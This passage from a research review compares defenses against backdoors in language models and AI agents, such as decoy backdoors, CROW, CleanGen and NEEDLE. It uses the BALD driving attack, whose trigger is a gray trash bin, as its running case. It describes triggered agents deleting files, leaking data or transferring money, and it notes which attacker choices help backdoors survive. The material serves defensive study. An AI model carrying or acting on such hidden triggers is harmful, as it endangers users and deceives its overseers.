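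The scenario trigger also relies on the model's written verdict about the invented law. Ordinary driving examples go straight to normal reasoning, so training on them might teach the model to skip the verdict. That could disable the trigger even if the model learned nothing new about trash bins.

For the knowledge trigger, much depends on how the defender builds the clean prompts. If the prompts contain no retrieved records, the training doesn't cover the part of the input where the trigger phrase appears, and the backdoor could survive well. If the defender instead fills the prompts from the contaminated database and pairs them with correct decisions, some prompts would contain a marked record, and the defender would unknowingly be doing adversarial fine-tuning. If that removed the backdoor, the marked records would be harmless.

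The closest experiment to a scenario trigger is in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), which describes a backdoor in a vision-language-action model controlling a robot from camera images. The trigger is a cue attached to an object in view. Clean fine-tuning for 1,000 steps lowered the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 77.4%, and 5,000 steps lowered it to 73.4%. Success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2% after the longer training, so part of the drop in attack success probably came from the robot getting worse at handling objects in general. This backdoor survived fine-tuning better than BALD's word trigger, but the success rate of BadVLA, an earlier robot backdoor, fell to between 32% and 39% in the comparison in *Inject Once Survive Later*. The attacks differ in too many ways for these figures to show that an object is a more durable trigger than a word.

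### Word triggers and topic triggers

Das and colleagues compared the two more directly, using the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Their attacker builds the model and controls all of its training, as in BALD. The attacker wants the model to write with a bias about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Two of the five attacks, CBA and EmbedX, produce the bias when the prompt contains certain words, while the other three produce it whenever the prompt is about the topic.

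The researchers then applied two defenses that don't require knowing the trigger. CROW fine-tunes the model to keep its internal state changing smoothly from layer to layer, because that state changes fairly smoothly on clean inputs but fluctuates on triggered ones. CleanGen leaves the model unchanged and compares the probability it gives each token during generation with the probability from a clean reference model. If the suspect model's probability is far higher, CleanGen uses a token from the reference model instead.

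GPT-5-nano rated how negative each answer was, from 0 to 1 after rescaling. The original model scored 0.13. The table shows the average ratings for the attacks that aimed at negative bias, and the model's MMLU score after CROW. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which the original model scored 0.46.

| Attack | Trigger | No defense | After CROW | With CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
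|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| VPI | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Preference training | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

CROW failed against VPI, one of the topic attacks. In the version of VPI with all the training data poisoned, negativity about Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67 after the defense. But CROW reduced the effect of the topic attack that used supervised fine-tuning to the original model's level, and it only partly removed EmbedX, a word attack. So being a topic does not in itself make a trigger harder to remove.

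The source of VPI's training text may better explain its survival. GPT-4 wrote VPI's poisoned answers, whereas the data for the other attacks came from Llama-2 itself. Das and colleagues suggest that the better data made VPI more effective initially, which could also make it harder to remove. GPT-4 also wrote much of the training data for BALD's scenario trigger, so BALD-scene might last longer because of its training text, regardless of the trigger.

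CROW also did serious damage to the model's general ability. Guessing scores about 0.25 on MMLU, so a fall from 0.46 to 0.32 wipes out roughly two thirds of the model's advantage over chance. CleanGen kept MMLU scores between 0.44 and 0.48 and brought every attack close to the original model's rating. (A summary row in the paper lists averages of about 0.24 for some attacks under CleanGen, but the individual scores contradict it.)

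CleanGen needs a second, reference model running all the time, which roughly doubles the computation. In these tests, the reference was the exact model the attacker had started from, and a driving developer would have trouble finding an equally good one. A general-purpose model would disagree with the suspect model for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, such as the required output format, and CleanGen might then replace tokens that the driving task needs. A developer who already had a clean model that drove as well as the suspect one would have no reason to keep the suspect one.

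These results only partly carry over to actions. A defense can make an answer slightly less hostile, but a car either accelerates toward the trash bin or doesn't, so a fall in negativity from 0.21 to 0.15 has no obvious equivalent in ASR. The bias also runs through a whole answer, which gives CleanGen many chances to correct it, whereas BALD's decision is a word or two at the end. CleanGen would probably have to interrupt the false reasoning earlier, and it might well do so, since a clean model would never cite a law about gray trash bins.

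### Planting a decoy backdoor and removing it

In another approach, the defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger. The defender hopes this also removes the original backdoor, whose trigger is unknown.

Lin and colleagues developed a version of this called Locphylax, which assumes no knowledge of the trigger, the attacker's target or the way the backdoor got in. They noticed that when they added new backdoors to a poisoned model, the internal states for the old and new triggers ended up close together in the last layer. Locphylax strengthens this effect by installing two decoys and adding a term to the training loss that pulls them together:

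$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{j=1}^{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{i \in I_j} \lVert h_i - \mu_k \rVert^2.$$

Here $I_j$ is the set of examples with decoy trigger $j$, $h_i$ is the model's last-layer state for example $i$, and $\mu_k$ is the average state for decoy $k$. States for inputs with the unknown trigger tend to move into the same region as the decoys' states, and the model tends to give those inputs the decoys' response. The defender then retrains the model to answer the decoy triggers normally, and it usually starts answering the unknown trigger normally too.

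Locphylax reduced the average ASR to 5.9% on Mistral, 2.9% on Llama and 4.4% on Qwen, with little change in accuracy. Clean fine-tuning did much worse on the same models. However, every trigger was a fixed string, and in the main tests the backdoor only added the word "Aha" to the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues also tried a backdoor that produced harmful text after an opening refusal, and Locphylax stopped it on both models. That test had only 26 examples, so the true ASR could be as high as about 13%. None of the tests used a trigger like BALD's trash bin or involved an action.

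In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied the decoy approach with triggers and actions closer to BALD's. Their agents, all based on Qwen3-8B, use software tools for everyday tasks, office work and banking. The trigger might be the user's location (such as Reykjavik), an internet address in a certain range, a request in a particular language, or a formal writing style. The harmful actions include deleting a directory, emailing a file to an outsider and transferring money. Most of these triggers are circumstances rather than odd phrases, although the location and address still reach the model as text in its standing instructions.

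Before the poisoned agents act, they generate text saying that they have detected a trigger, much as BALD's models generate text citing an invented law. This let Huang and colleagues measure recognition of the trigger separately from the harmful action. They ran 115 valid experiments, each with a different pairing of an unknown backdoor and a decoy whose trigger and action both differed from the backdoor's. Installing the decoy had the following results.

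| Result of installing the decoy | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Unknown backdoor erased | 56 |
| Unknown backdoor rerouted | 19 |
| Unknown backdoor partly survived | 10 |
| Unknown backdoor persisted | 15 |
| Decoy failed to install | 15 |

These figures are counts, but because the decoy took hold in exactly 100 experiments, the first four are also percentages of those experiments. The paper's abstract describes the 56% as a share of all 115 experiments, but 56 out of 115 is 49%. A failed decoy is a minor problem in practice, because the defender knows its trigger and can see that it didn't install.

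When a backdoor is rerouted, the model still recognizes the old trigger but no longer carries out the old action, and it may carry out the decoy's action instead. For example, a request in Japanese that used to make the agent email a file might now make it transfer money. Huang and colleagues call this an action takeover, but the old trigger set off the decoy's action at least half the time in only eight of the 19 rerouted cases. In many of the others, the agent seems to have recognized the trigger without carrying out either action. Counting erased and rerouted backdoors together, the original action had nearly disappeared in 75 of the 100 experiments. Huang and colleagues also found a few backdoors in the erased group that still set off the decoy's action, but without the usual announcement.

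In the experiments, the decoys' actions came from the same list of harmful actions. A real defender should choose a harmless action, such as printing a fixed sentence, so that a rerouted trigger would do no damage.

No backdoor persisted when the decoy had the same type of trigger, for example when both responded to a language. This could help a defender who can guess the type. But triggers of the same type also shared an announcement, such as "Language trigger detected!", and Huang and colleagues think this shared phrase allowed the decoy to take over. A real attacker would use different words, which the defender wouldn't know, so the backdoor might persist even if the decoy had the same type of trigger.

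The source of the poisoned examples mattered here too. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the decoy especially well and trained them again on examples written by a different language model. The new backdoors worked just as well at first, but the decoy then erased four of the five. The test was small, but its result fits the explanation for VPI's survival. How long a backdoor lasts may depend as much on how the attacker writes the training examples as on the kind of trigger.

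### After the decoy is gone

The defender then trains the agent to behave normally when it sees the decoy's trigger. According to Huang and colleagues, this removed almost all the remaining unknown backdoors. In the 40 runs with detailed results, the unknown backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 21 of the 22 where the agent was trained simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of the 18 where it was trained to announce the trigger and then decline the harmful action. The researchers acknowledge that these runs over-represent backdoors that installing the decoy had already weakened, so the success rate may be lower against backdoors that are harder to remove.

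The study doesn't compare the decoy method with the same amount of ordinary clean training, so it's unclear how many of the 56 backdoors clean training alone would have removed. Lin and colleagues made that comparison on simpler backdoors, and clean training did much worse.

Performance on ordinary tasks changed little. The unmodified Qwen3-8B completed only 50% to 69% of them, depending on the type of task, and the cleaned agents stayed in about the same range.

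An agent can also stop acting on a trigger without forgetting it. In the three models where Huang and colleagues checked this, agents that had learned to announce and decline still recognized the decoy's trigger every time. They also examined one cleaned agent with a method that estimates the likely output words at each layer. Words connected with the original trigger were still among the top ten candidates in some layers, although the final answer was normal. This leftover recognition could make it easier for later training to restore the attack, but they didn't test that, so it's unclear how much it matters.

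Attackers can also install several backdoors in one model. When Huang and colleagues trained agents with two to four backdoors each, a decoy erased only 28 of 78 (about 36%). Most of the additional backdoors that survived were rerouted or weakened. In a follow-up test, removing the decoy afterwards still cleared 19 of the 21 backdoors.

In a separate test, the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained the agent to ignore it. This also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors (87%). Training against the internet-address trigger was the least effective. Afterward, one agent still transferred money every time a user wrote in French. BALD's attacker could put a word trigger and a scenario trigger in the same model, and a developer who found and removed the first might wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

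### When the defender knows the trigger

Fine-tuning against a known trigger does not always remove the backdoor. In BALD, adversarial fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 0%. Kim and colleagues tested a similar method, which adds the trigger to ordinary prompts and trains the model to give its normal answers, but the average ASR was still about 30% on both models. It was 1% or less for the insult and refusal backdoors but between 84% and 91.5% for the one that put a secret key into code.

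The training prompts probably explain the difference. They came from a general collection of instructions, whereas the code backdoor responds to the trigger only when the user asks for a program. The model learned to ignore the trigger on the kinds of prompts it was trained on and kept the backdoor elsewhere. Jiao and colleagues retrained and tested their model on the same highway task, so their test could not have revealed this problem. It could easily arise with a knowledge trigger. A defender who found the phrase "in Arcane parlance" and trained the model to ignore it in queries might leave the model just as responsive to it in a retrieved record.

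Retraining a model on a slightly wrong guess at the trigger could be worse than not guessing. In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), the best-known early study of how backdoors survive retraining, models kept hidden behaviors through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The adversarial training used prompts that provoked the bad behavior without the real trigger, and it seems to have taught the models to recognize the real trigger more precisely. BALD's boundary data are designed to have the same effect. A defender who suspected trash bins in general and retrained the model on blue ones would help the attacker reduce false alarms.

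Kim and colleagues propose NEEDLE, an alternative that edits the weights directly, without training. It assumes the defender knows the trigger and where it goes in the prompt, and can access the model's weights. The defender runs the model with and without the trigger and averages its internal states in each case. The difference between the averages, after a small correction and scaling to length one, gives a direction $b$ associated with the backdoor. The simplest edit would stop each layer from writing anything along $b$. But $b$ overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, and in one test this edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points.

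NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix $R$. It takes the part of $b$ that lies outside them and uses it to change each output matrix $W$:

$$u = (I - RR^\top)\,b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

The new matrix satisfies $b^\top W' = 0$ because $b^\top u = \lVert u \rVert^2$, so the layer no longer writes along the backdoor direction. It also satisfies $R^\top W' = R^\top W$ because $R^\top u = 0$, so the layer's contribution to refusal stays the same. The method also corrects for the small shifts that build up as it edits one layer after another.

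NEEDLE cut the average ASR to 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen, including 0% for the code backdoors, and reduced general ability by less than 1%. CROW left ASR at 5% on Gemma, where it reduced the model's ability by about 15%, and at 63% on Qwen. NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse, with up to 15.5% ASR, because the attacker's target there overlaps with the directions NEEDLE protects. The main tests used models with about four billion parameters and an attacker who could add poisoned data but not control the training, whereas BALD's attacker could do both.

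These methods face a problem with scenario triggers that did not arise in any of the studies. Kim and colleagues count a backdoor as removed when the model answers a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent. *TMT* (2026), a defense for robots that see through cameras, uses the same idea in training. It collects matching views of a task with and without the trigger, then trains the robot to respond to both with the action the poisoned model chose for the clean view. This is convenient because the correct answers come from the poisoned model itself.

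Training the car to behave as though the trigger weren't there works for a phrase such as "in Arcane parlance", which shouldn't affect the driving. A gray trash bin in the lane should affect it, so a car trained to ignore the bin would no longer accelerate on purpose but might drive into the bin at its current speed. NEEDLE could fail in a similar way, because the difference between scenes with and without a bin includes the model's knowledge that something is in the way. The defender should compare the gray bin with a blue one in the same place, since the right decision is then the same in both scenes. BALD's boundary scenarios, which the attacker needed to make the trigger precise, would be suitable examples for removing the backdoor.
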